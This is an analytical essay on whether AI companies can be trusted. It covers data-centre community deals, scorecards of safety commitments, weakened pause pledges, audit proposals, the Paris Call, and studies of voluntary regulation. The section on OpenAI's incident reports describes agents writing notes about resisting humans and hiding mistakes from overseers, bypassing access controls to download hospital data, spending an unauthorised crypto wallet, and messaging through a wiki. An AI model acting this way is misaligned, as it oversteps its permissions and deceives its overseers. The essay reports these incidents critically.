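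Regulators can act before a company asks. In August the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power supplier, voted to create a separate, higher rate for data centres (PYMNTS, *Grassroots Backlash Forces Big Tech to Rewrite Data Center Playbook*, 2026). The US Senate has also advanced an energy bill that would require developers to cover data centres' energy costs (Greenwood, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, 2026).

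OpenAI promised a separate plan for each site in Stargate, its data centre programme. Its *Stargate Community* describes two of these plans. In Michigan, OpenAI's partners Oracle and Related Digital are working with the utility DTE Energy to supply a site from existing power stations, with extra battery storage that the project pays for. In Texas, another partner plans to build generation and storage to supply most of a site's power. If these terms are in the supply contracts, a utility could enforce them, but the residents whose bills are at stake probably couldn't.

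Although the payments to communities are large for the towns, they are a small expense for the companies. Payments from Amazon, Meta and Google total about $3 billion over several years, or half a percent of what the four biggest data-centre builders expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. The payments are weak evidence of a company's intentions, because a careless company could afford them too.

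The best-known payment went to teachers in Louisiana, who received $50,000 bonuses after Meta began building a huge data centre there. Curi expects more payments like this, because most data centre jobs end when construction does.

Water gets less attention in the companies' offers than in the protests. Stan reports that much of the anger is about water and energy. Amazon has promised to publish more about its use of both, and PYMNTS says companies are investing in local water systems. Published figures can settle a dispute, as they might have over Meta's water use in El Paso, but only if residents believe them. So far, the companies mostly measure their own use.

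Outsiders can't easily check the electricity figures either. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) reported in April that the federal government was running three voluntary pilot surveys of data centre energy use. Each participating company had to report on only one of its data centres. The government planned a mandatory survey later, which would do more to make the companies' figures credible than any pledge to be open.

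### A data centre by another name

On 5 November, two days after the vote, OpenAI published a National Community Compact and a "Compute Campus Policy Blueprint". OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* presents them as new commitments to the communities where it builds and policy proposals for sharing the benefits more widely. The plans include money for free school lunches, parks, emergency services and other local priorities. OpenAI also wants people to call the buildings "compute campuses" rather than data centres.

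OpenAI said it was already preparing the pledges before the vote, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*. This is probably true, even though the timing looks like a reaction to the defeat, because Axios had reported the new name on 1 November.

OpenAI's renaming of data centres as "compute campuses" is pure messaging, because the building uses the same power under either name. "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse," the brand strategist Allen Adamson said in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026). Some policymakers and consumer advocates dismissed the new name as a gimmick. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Curi that the company chose it to "provoke that conversation".

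He has a point, since the new name got reporters to write about a policy document they might otherwise have ignored. Residents who stop listening at the words "data centre" will never find out what OpenAI is offering. But people expect a campus to be busy, and a finished data centre employs very few people. Someone who supported a campus and got a windowless building with a small staff might well feel tricked.

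A randomised experiment could cheaply test the effect of the name. It would need to measure trust in the developer as well as support for the project, because a pleasant name might easily raise support without raising trust.

### Who pays for the new power station

In January, seven companies that build or run data centres told three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, that they would pay their "fair share" of electricity costs. Axios' *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises* (2026) lists the companies as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix. The senators complained that none of the companies had explained how it would pay its share, and kept investigating.

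They published their report in October. Its main finding was that none of the seven companies accepted that it should pay for new power infrastructure needed only because of its data centre. The companies said they were willing to cover the direct cost of serving their sites, but argued that other customers might also benefit from new power stations and lines. *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026), in TIME, first reported the findings, and InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026) summarises that account in Ukrainian.

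Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion power station because a data centre is coming, and the data centre uses 70% of its output. If the company pays only for what it uses, it pays $700 million, and other customers pay $300 million for a power station they didn't ask for. Under the senators' principle, the company would pay the full $1 billion. Either arrangement could be called paying a "fair share", so residents who hear that promise can't tell which one the company is offering.

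The companies' position has some merit. If the town grows and uses the remaining 30%, charging the data centre for the whole power station would be unfair, because residents needed it too. A large new customer can also lower everyone else's bills by sharing the cost of the existing grid, and OpenAI says its Michigan site will do this. But if the town doesn't grow, or the data centre closes early, the other customers are left paying for capacity nobody uses.

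The utility Entergy wants to buy a power station in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Analysts think the main reason is Meta's planned $50 billion data centre, which would draw 4,500 megawatts, about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. The purchase could add an estimated $8 to $13 a month to the average Entergy customer's bill. Meta denies that its project is responsible for the cost.

A teacher's $50,000 bonus would cover the $13 monthly increase for more than 300 years. An Entergy customer elsewhere in the state would pay the increase without getting a bonus. Generous payments near a site can therefore win over the neighbours while leaving many others with good reason to be angry.

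The senators also concluded that exempting computer equipment from sales tax may be worth more to developers than any property tax break. Graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, make up about 39% of the cost of an average one-gigawatt AI data centre. In a $10 billion data centre they would cost $3.9 billion, and exempting them from a 5% sales tax would save the owner $195 million. Five such exemptions would be worth nearly as much as everything Amazon has promised communities over five years.

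Google's pledge to pay full property tax on land and buildings doesn't affect this exemption, which nearly 40 states offer. States have a reason to offer it, since developers can often choose between several states. But the AI Now Institute's *Economic Development*, a critical account of the industry's economic promises, says that the few states that have calculated the return lose between 52 and 70 cents on every dollar of these exemptions. Those states may not be typical.

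Some companies told the senators that a data centre permanently employs about one person per megawatt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site, which would use as much electricity as about 100,000 households, would employ about 100 people once construction ended. Several companies declined to give full figures for permanent staff, which suggests that the figures are low.

Three Democrats wrote the report a month before an election, and their publicity overstated its findings. Targeted News Service carried Warren's press release, whose headline declared that the companies "Will Continue Using NDAs". This was unfair to Microsoft, which had told the investigators it would stop requiring NDAs from local governments, and to Amazon, which had announced a similar policy.

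Google's position is less clear. The senators said Google would not agree to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local governments. Two weeks later, Levy and Huamani listed it among the companies that said they had stopped requiring officials to sign them. Google may have changed its policy in between, or it may still ask officials to sign without requiring it.

### Why the votes did not test the offers

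Hardly any of the offers had reached residents by the November votes, so we can't use the votes to judge whether enforceable terms make a town less hostile than friendly letters do. Meta announced its fund in August, Amazon announced its commitments in October, and OpenAI's compact came after the votes. None of the three had time to affect a school budget or a water bill before residents voted.

The January pledges on power costs had more time to take effect, but the first quarter of 2026 was still the worst on record for stalled projects, and opposition kept spreading until November. However, many of the first quarter's disputes must have started before the pledges, and a pledge to ask regulators for a new rate cannot affect household bills until they approve it.

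The ballot questions also gave voters no way to reward a better offer. An Ohio town that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts shut out both a company that would have paid for its own power station and one that would have charged households for it. A developer offering good terms therefore suffers from other developers' bad reputations.

A fair test would compare two similar towns where developers proposed similar projects on different terms. We have only a few individual cases. OpenAI's partners designed the power supply for their Michigan site to avoid affecting other customers' rates, but people were still protesting in Saline, Michigan, on 30 July against a data centre that Related Digital was developing for Oracle and OpenAI. Good terms on electricity evidently didn't satisfy everyone, but people who stopped objecting wouldn't have been at the protest, so we can't tell from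 it whether the terms won anyone over.

The Louisiana bonuses are no better as a test. They came after construction had begun, so they can't explain why officials approved the project, though they might affect how residents respond if Meta wants to expand.

Activists elsewhere say the offers haven't changed their minds. Sam Burleigh, who helped found a group opposing a possible Amazon-backed project in Montour County, Pennsylvania, called Amazon's commitments "propaganda". In Minnesota, an environmental group has sued over two prospective Google data centres. The group's director, Kathryn Hoffman, said Google was doing more public relations but not disclosing more of the critical details. However, organised opponents are the hardest to persuade, and a developer only needs to win over a majority of the town.

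### Whether payment buys trust or only consent

The day before Levy and Huamani's report appeared, President Trump urged the companies to pay people and communities a "dividend" if they wanted their data centres to be popular. Some critics call such payments bribes. Both sides assume the money might work. It may, but it could get a data centre built without making anyone trust its owner.

A developer might sign a contract to pay a county $10 million a year and lose its operating permit if it misses a payment. Residents could accept this deal without believing anything the developer says. The contract makes trust less necessary, which is good for the county and probably enough for the developer. But it wouldn't make residents more likely to believe the company's claims that its AI models are safe.

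Consent based only on payment also extends only to what the contract covers. If the company later wants to double the size of the site, it has to bargain again with people who have little reason to help. A company that had kept its informal promises about noise and traffic would be in a better position. Trust may grow out of a paid agreement, but slowly, and only if the company behaves well in ways the contract doesn't require.

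How the money is used probably matters too. Drew Nations, a developer in North Carolina, thinks companies should shield neighbours from noise, hide the buildings from view and give up property-tax breaks. Each of these directly addresses a common complaint. Free school lunches are welcome, but they don't help a family kept awake by cooling fans, and that family could easily see them as a distraction.

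Senate Republicans' campaign organisation told the industry much the same in an August memo. It said the technology sector must "fix the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy" and answer questions including who benefits and who pays. Advertising alone can't improve a company's answers to those two questions, because they depend on the terms it offers communities.

The timing of the current offers may limit how much trust they can win. Burleigh said Amazon made its commitments because it had met more resistance than it expected and needed a way to overcome it. The experiments on penance suggest that people give little credit for a sacrifice they think someone had to make. Companies had known since the autumn of 2025 that local opposition was becoming a serious problem, and most of them announced their largest payments about a year later. A company would get full credit for generosity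 only if it made its offer in a town that hadn't organised against it, where it could probably have got the permit for less.

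## Whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

Residents can find out whether a developer has paid their town what it promised, but AI safety promises are much harder to check. Most are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires and no regulator enforces. Evidence on whether companies keep them comes mainly from academics and campaigners who read what the companies publish.

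### The promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises about AI safety to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) checked all 16 companies against the wording they had agreed to.

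The promises were hard to check as worded. In one, companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without saying what would count. The researchers therefore divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company's rewards for reporting software flaws cover its AI systems. A company got a point for each yes supported by documents it had published by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

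Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and agreed on 76% of them. Had they scored by coin toss, they would have agreed on about half, so quite a few of the points were judgement calls. The whole team settled these by discussion.

| Score | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
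| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI, Scale AI (40% in one table), Palantir (47% in one table) |
| 13% | Apple |

The average company scored 53%. The next table gives the average for each promise.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| To mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| To publish what their models can and can't do | 64% |
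| To research risks to society | 55% |
| To share information about dangers with governments and each other | 53% |
| To attack their own models in search of dangers, with outside help ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| To help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| To reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| To protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because Palantir gets none of the three available points in the researchers' text and all three in their table.

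A company can score zero without having broken its promise, because one that guards its model weights well but never mentions it scores the same as one that leaves them unguarded. Some silence is reasonable, since details of the security measures could help someone steal the weights. But each of the three points on weight security went to at least one company, so the others could probably have published more.

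The scoring was also lenient in other ways. A company with no audio or image models got all four points for marking audio and images, 13% of the total. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Since the companies' own documents were the only evidence, a convincing false claim could have earned a point.

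Anthropic scored zero on its promise to help address society's greatest challenges. The score means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence by the end of 2024. One example given in the promise is early cancer detection, which is close to the kind of result Dario Amodei is now counting on to restore trust. None of the 16 companies got the point for helping citizens understand what AI can and can't do, even though an informative advertising campaign might have been enough to earn it.

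The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The association publishes guidance on safety practices, which may have helped its members score higher. But its members are also the large developers the White House had most in mind when it wrote the promises.

The study can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. All 16 report their models' capabilities, for instance, but they would surely do that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a promise, companies should publish a report on what they have done to keep it.

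### Newer grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a scorecard of AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table compares their overall grades with those of the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. "Safety frameworks" are companies' documents on how they will handle dangerous models, and "existential safety" means preparation for AI that could escape human control.

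| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

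Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point, and the institute added a reviewer and two indicators between the two editions. The reviewers saw no evidence from after 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face hack in July.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's fears about advanced AI. A panel more sceptical of those fears would probably have put less weight on existential safety and given higher grades. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies like itself that release their models openly and let customers decide which safety controls to build in.

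Like the White House study, the index relies mostly on what companies publish, though five of the nine also answered a survey. The institute admits it has to assume official reports are truthful. If a company exaggerated its testing, it might well receive a higher grade than it deserved.

The reviewers found gaps that don't depend on whether the companies are honest. Almost no company had a properly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. One reviewer accused companies of promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. That charge would be especially serious for Anthropic, which markets itself on safety and received the highest grade, a C+.

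### The promise to pause

Besides promising tests and reports, some companies had said they would stop developing a model if it came close to certain danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company weakening its safety commitments. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit it to pausing regardless of what its competitors did. In version 3.0, the company promises only to consider a pause, and even that depends on its competitors. OpenAI has updated its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

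The main reason on record for dropping safety commitments is competition, which is a reasonable concern. If one company stops development while the others continue, it loses customers and researchers, and someone less careful may release the same dangerous model a few months later. But if every company is careful only if the others are, none of them has to be careful. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board", presumably because competitors find it easier to drop a promise once the company best known for safety has dropped it.

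A joint pause would avoid the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed one this year, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. But it would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms each can verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### Telling safety-washing from a change of circumstances

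Safety-washing means presenting a company as more careful about AI risks than its conduct supports. A company that weakens a promise may have been safety-washing all along, or it may have made the promise sincerely and then hit an unexpected problem. Outsiders can't see its motives, but they can ask whether it should have expected the problem. If a new law forbade a test that a company had promised to run, it would be unfair to blame the company for stopping. But AI companies knew they had competitors when they promised to pause. A company that only meant to pause alongside its rivals could have said so, though the promise would have sounded less impressive and earned it less credit.

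The companies weakened their pledges as their models became more powerful, which fits both explanations. A dishonest company would want to drop its promise once keeping it began to require sacrifice, but an honest company would also discover at about that point how much sacrifice the promise required.

A company that says it can't pause because its competitors won't ought to want a rule that binds all of them, itself included. Whether it supports such a rule is more revealing than the excuse. The institute told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their public policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments, which makes the excuse less convincing when they use it. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 counts in its favour, though a rule about pausing would restrict it far more.

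A sincere company should also replace the old promise with something outsiders can check. Under its new framework, Anthropic offers outside reviews of its risk reports and of whether it follows its own procedures. Reviewers considered the framework the most detailed in the industry but noted that the company had "no independent audit" of its safety tests. The framework does replace the old promise, but much of its value depends on reviews that outsiders can't judge until they appear.

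Punishing only the companies that break their safety commitments would be a mistake. DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, so they have had none to weaken. If breaking a commitment hurt a company's reputation more than never making one, companies would have a reason not to make any.

### What an outside auditor could see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check companies' safety claims using information unavailable to the public. Auditors would examine the inside of the models, how the company trained them and how it divides its computing power between projects. They would also read records of how managers made decisions and interview staff.

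An auditor could inspect the security of a company's model weights on site, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish a conclusion without telling thieves anything useful. An auditor could also examine models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders otherwise never see.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is about as good as today's best outside assessments, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. Auditors couldn't rule out that the company had deceived them about something important until the fourth level, so for now even a very good audit would leave the public relying partly on the company's word.

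Audits have an obvious weakness when a company chooses and pays its auditor, because the auditor then has a reason not to upset the company. AI companies already have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered money to some of their outside testers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and companies to use standard contracts so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, which suggests that they don't think disclosure and standard contracts are enough.

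Audits could fail even if everyone involved were honest. An auditor might check a single model carefully and miss a danger in how the company uses it. Companies change their models constantly, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If companies know the criteria in advance, they can prepare for the test without becoming safer, and the audit becomes what the paper calls a "checkbox exercise". Proposed remedies include continuous monitoring and a body to supervise AI auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

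The paper has nearly 50 authors, some of whom work for organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably get more work. The group of people who assess AI companies is also fairly small. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the auditing paper, and Robert Trager worked on the auditing paper and graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but agreement between these reports is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

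The public may not believe an auditor either, since the source of a message mattered little in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. Regulators, insurers and large customers may be the first to use an audit, because they have time to read it.

### When a company publishes its own failures

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, for example by browsing websites and running programs. According to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), the first reports described a model in training that left notes 27 times telling itself not to be subservient to humans. Another model's notes were about concealing mistakes from the person overseeing it.

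By mid-October there were 19 reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an agent that bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Its written reasoning during the task repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical. During a test, another model found a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given and spent money from it.

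People who already distrust AI companies will find plenty of support for their view in these reports, and anyone who judges companies by the number of incidents they publish will think worse of OpenAI than of a company that publishes none. The industry has no common standard for disclosure, so we can learn very little from the count. A company's count may be low because its models behave well, because it doesn't look for problems, or because it doesn't publish the ones it finds.

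Still, the reports are fairly good evidence of candour. They give specific facts, some of which others could contradict, and they embarrass the companies that wrote them. OpenAI admitted that an automated grader had not consistently marked down the hospital-data agent, which may have taught the model that cheating is rewarded. It also listed changes it had made, such as cutting models off from the live internet during training and tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* that Altman said none of the incidents still to be disclosed was as severe as those already public, a claim that a later leak could disprove.

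OpenAI deserves only partial credit for promising an incident reporting system, because it didn't act entirely by choice. Outsiders caught its agents using a German wiki as a message board before the company said anything, and it made the promise in response. The system is also voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold an incident.

A model spent the cryptocurrency on 26 June, OpenAI discovered this in September, and the report came out in mid-October. OpenAI took more than two months to notice, which reflects on its competence. Only the weeks between discovery and publication bear on its honesty, and it must have spent some of that time finding out what had happened. The experiments on apology suggest that people forgive incompetence more readily than dishonesty, so OpenAI would do well to publish when each incident happened and when it was discovered.

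### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI's reputation for candour also depends on how it treats employees who talk to outsiders. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from 9 October, covers the company's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

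Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals may have made other staff afraid to disagree openly about safety.

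Both accounts could be mostly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something they shouldn't, and any company with an outside evaluator needs rules against that. But a company could also use such rules to get rid of people who were too frank. To judge between them, we would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy said and whether OpenAI had enforced it against people who shared information for other reasons. OpenAI has most of this information but may have legal reasons not to publish it.

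Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make outside scrutiny less useful. Auditors need to interview staff, and an engineer who thinks a colleague lost his job over a conversation with METR will be careful about what she tells the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce the damage by saying plainly what employees may tell an evaluator. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in third-party safety monitors.

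### The Paris Call

The newest set of promises is Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which governments and companies signed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer listed Sakana AI, leaving nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

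For example, the declaration commits developers to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows outsiders very little access today could keep that promise without changing anything. The declaration doesn't specify who counts as a qualified evaluator, how much evaluators should see or who decides what is appropriate.

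The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has no effect on a company in a country without such standards. They agree to share information about serious incidents, but only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. There are no common risk limits of the kind the pause pledges once relied on, and no penalty for a company that ignores these commitments.

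Some of the promises are firmer. Developers commit to being able to shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use, and an auditor with enough access could test this. All signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists, but the declaration sets no deadline for creating it.

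## Whether voluntary commitments head off regulation

The companies that signed the Paris Call promised little that would change how they work. Even a weak promise can help an industry a lot if it persuades people that a law is unnecessary. Researchers have tested this mostly in environmental policy, where companies have made voluntary promises for decades, and their results conflict.

### How a small step could defeat a strict law

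*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) models policy as a line from the status quo to a strict law, with a voluntary step by companies in between. In this model, people support whichever available option is closest to what they want.

Suppose policies lie on a line from 0, the status quo, to 100, the strict law. A voter whose ideal is 60 supports the law, because it is 40 points from her ideal and the status quo is 60 points away. If companies then voluntarily move to 30, she prefers that to the law, even though they have gone only halfway to what she wanted. If voters are spread evenly along the line, support for the law falls from 50% to 35%.

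Legislators could respond by proposing a weaker law. If the voluntary step is at 30, a law at 70 would win back half the voters. So a voluntary step may weaken a law without preventing it.

By the same arithmetic, a bolder step to 60 should cut support for the strict law to 20%, and a step to 30 by only half the companies should reduce support by about half as much. Malhotra and colleagues found a different pattern in experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, which covered six issues such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Modest voluntary steps made all three groups less supportive of strict laws when nearly every company in the industry took part. When only half took part, support for the law usually held up. Among voters and officials, a shallow step reduced support about as much as a deep one. People seem to have cared more about whether the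 whole industry acted than about how much it did.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks good conduct is rewarded. If a token effort reduces the demand for a law as much as a serious one, a company that only wants to avoid the law has no reason to make a serious one. But it doesn't help Gavin Baker's side much either, because one company with a better story, or even a better record, would change little while half its competitors stayed out. And a voter who stops demanding a strict law may just think it is no longer worth the trouble, without necessarily trusting anyone more.

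### Later experiments found less

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) repeated part of the work in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Across all participants, industry-wide action had no detectable effect on support for a law. Among those who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a drop that was only marginally significant.

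They also showed people real marketing material about Walmart's efforts to protect bees. This time support for regulation rose by about 3 points compared with people who hadn't seen the material. These participants thought the problem was already on its way to being fixed, which went with less support for a law. That was mostly offset by their belief that Walmart was less likely to fight the law, which went with more support, presumably because a law looks easier to pass if a giant retailer won't oppose it.

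In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that when a company announces a practice such as keeping hens out of cages, support can increase for a law requiring every company to do the same. The effect depended on a person's politics. It may occur because the announcement alerts people to a problem they hadn't thought about.

Kim and colleagues' other experiment, on Coca-Cola, is more relevant to trust. Some participants learned about the company's pledges on plastic waste, and some also learned whether it supported or opposed a bill requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges made people think Coca-Cola was more moral and credible, but did not make them more likely to adopt its position on the bill. If trust means relying on a company's word, Coca-Cola improved its image without gaining much trust. But participants may already have made up their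 minds about bottle deposits, whereas people have had less time to form fixed views about testing AI models.

Exposing companies' hollow promises also does little to increase public support for regulation. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, while others read supermarkets' claims about reducing plastic or car importers' claims about cutting emissions. A further group read the same claims followed by a magazine-style article calling them greenwashing.

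People who read the accusation believed it, and rated the companies' measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than readers of the neutral text did. But they were hardly more supportive of new laws than people who had read only the companies' claims. Their support for compulsory reporting was 0.16 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and their support for direct restrictions was no higher. Many people already wanted restrictions on plastic, so the article could do little to increase their support. The people it did persuade were mostly on the political right and had been less supportive of regulation to begin with.

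Critics who catch an AI company safety-washing can therefore expect to damage the credibility of its promise, but they can't count on the public to demand a law as a result. AI might be different, though. After reading the accusation about plastic, the Swiss participants put more responsibility on consumers, who can buy products with less packaging. People can't avoid the risk that a model escapes its test environment by changing what they buy. Kolcava suggests that people may react differently on issues where their own purchases make less difference, but he didn't test any such issues.

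### Why a company waits

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the companies had promised. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) examines when a company would choose to restrain itself.

In the model, a company can permanently adopt a costly restraint or wait. A regulator can force the same restraint on the company, but this costs both of them more, because the company has to handle paperwork and the regulator has to pay for inspections. Both therefore prefer voluntary restraint to regulation, though the company would most like no restraint at all.

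If the regulator were sure the company was about to act, she would wait. But if the company knew she was waiting, it would do nothing, and she would have to step in. So in equilibrium each acts at an unpredictable moment, and is just likely enough to act that the other is willing to keep waiting.

Write *c* for the company's yearly cost of restraint and *k* for the extra yearly cost of living under a regulator. Write *s* for the yearly benefit of restraint to the regulator, *q* for her yearly cost of enforcing it, and *r* for the rate at which both discount the future. The rates at which they act, per year, are then

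company: r(s − q) / q

regulator: rc / k

In this example, the discount rate is 10%, *c* is 30, *k* is 10 and *s* is 100. The table shows what happens when enforcement becomes more expensive.

| Regulator's yearly cost (*q*) | Company's rate | Regulator's rate | Chance that the regulator acts first | Average wait until someone acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 43% | 17 months |
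| 50 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% | 30 months |

In the model, a government is more likely to end up regulating when regulation is expensive, because a regulator who wants to avoid the expense tolerates more delay from a company, and the company takes advantage of that. AI regulators would need experts whom the companies also want to hire, so their costs are probably high. If the model is right, we should expect little voluntary restraint for a long time, often followed by a law.

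The option of acting voluntarily also delays the law, even if the company never uses it. So Egorov and Harstad find that the option helps companies and hurts the activists who want them restrained when there is an active regulator. Without a regulator, the option hurts companies and helps activists, since voluntary action is then all the activists can hope for.

The model assumes that a company can't undo its restraint, which fits AI poorly. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing. A regulator who has seen that has less reason to wait for voluntary action than the regulator in the model.

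Activists can try to make a company change sooner by boycotting it. In 1995, Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage platform, the Brent Spar. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%, and Shell gave in after two months. Activists also boycotted Nestlé for more than a decade over how it marketed infant formula, but had little success until regulators in many places stepped in. In a summary of their research, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*, Egorov and Harstad (2018) attribute the difference to competition, since drivers could easily buy petrol elsewhere while Nestlé had a dominant position.

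Several companies sell similar chatbots, so by this reasoning a boycott might well change a practice that only one of them follows. It would be much less effective against a practice they all share, such as releasing models without an independent safety review.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The nearest thing to a long-run test is Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies set up in 1989. Nash, who studied such codes, observes that trade associations impose them in industries that citizens and governments think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe. AI companies face similar distrust.

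King and Lenox describe how the programme began in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. The accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, did the most damage. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Everyone else blamed the industry as a whole, so the large companies concluded that they couldn't repair their reputations separately.

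The trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members had to follow ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed practices a company should set up but no results it had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent violations, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

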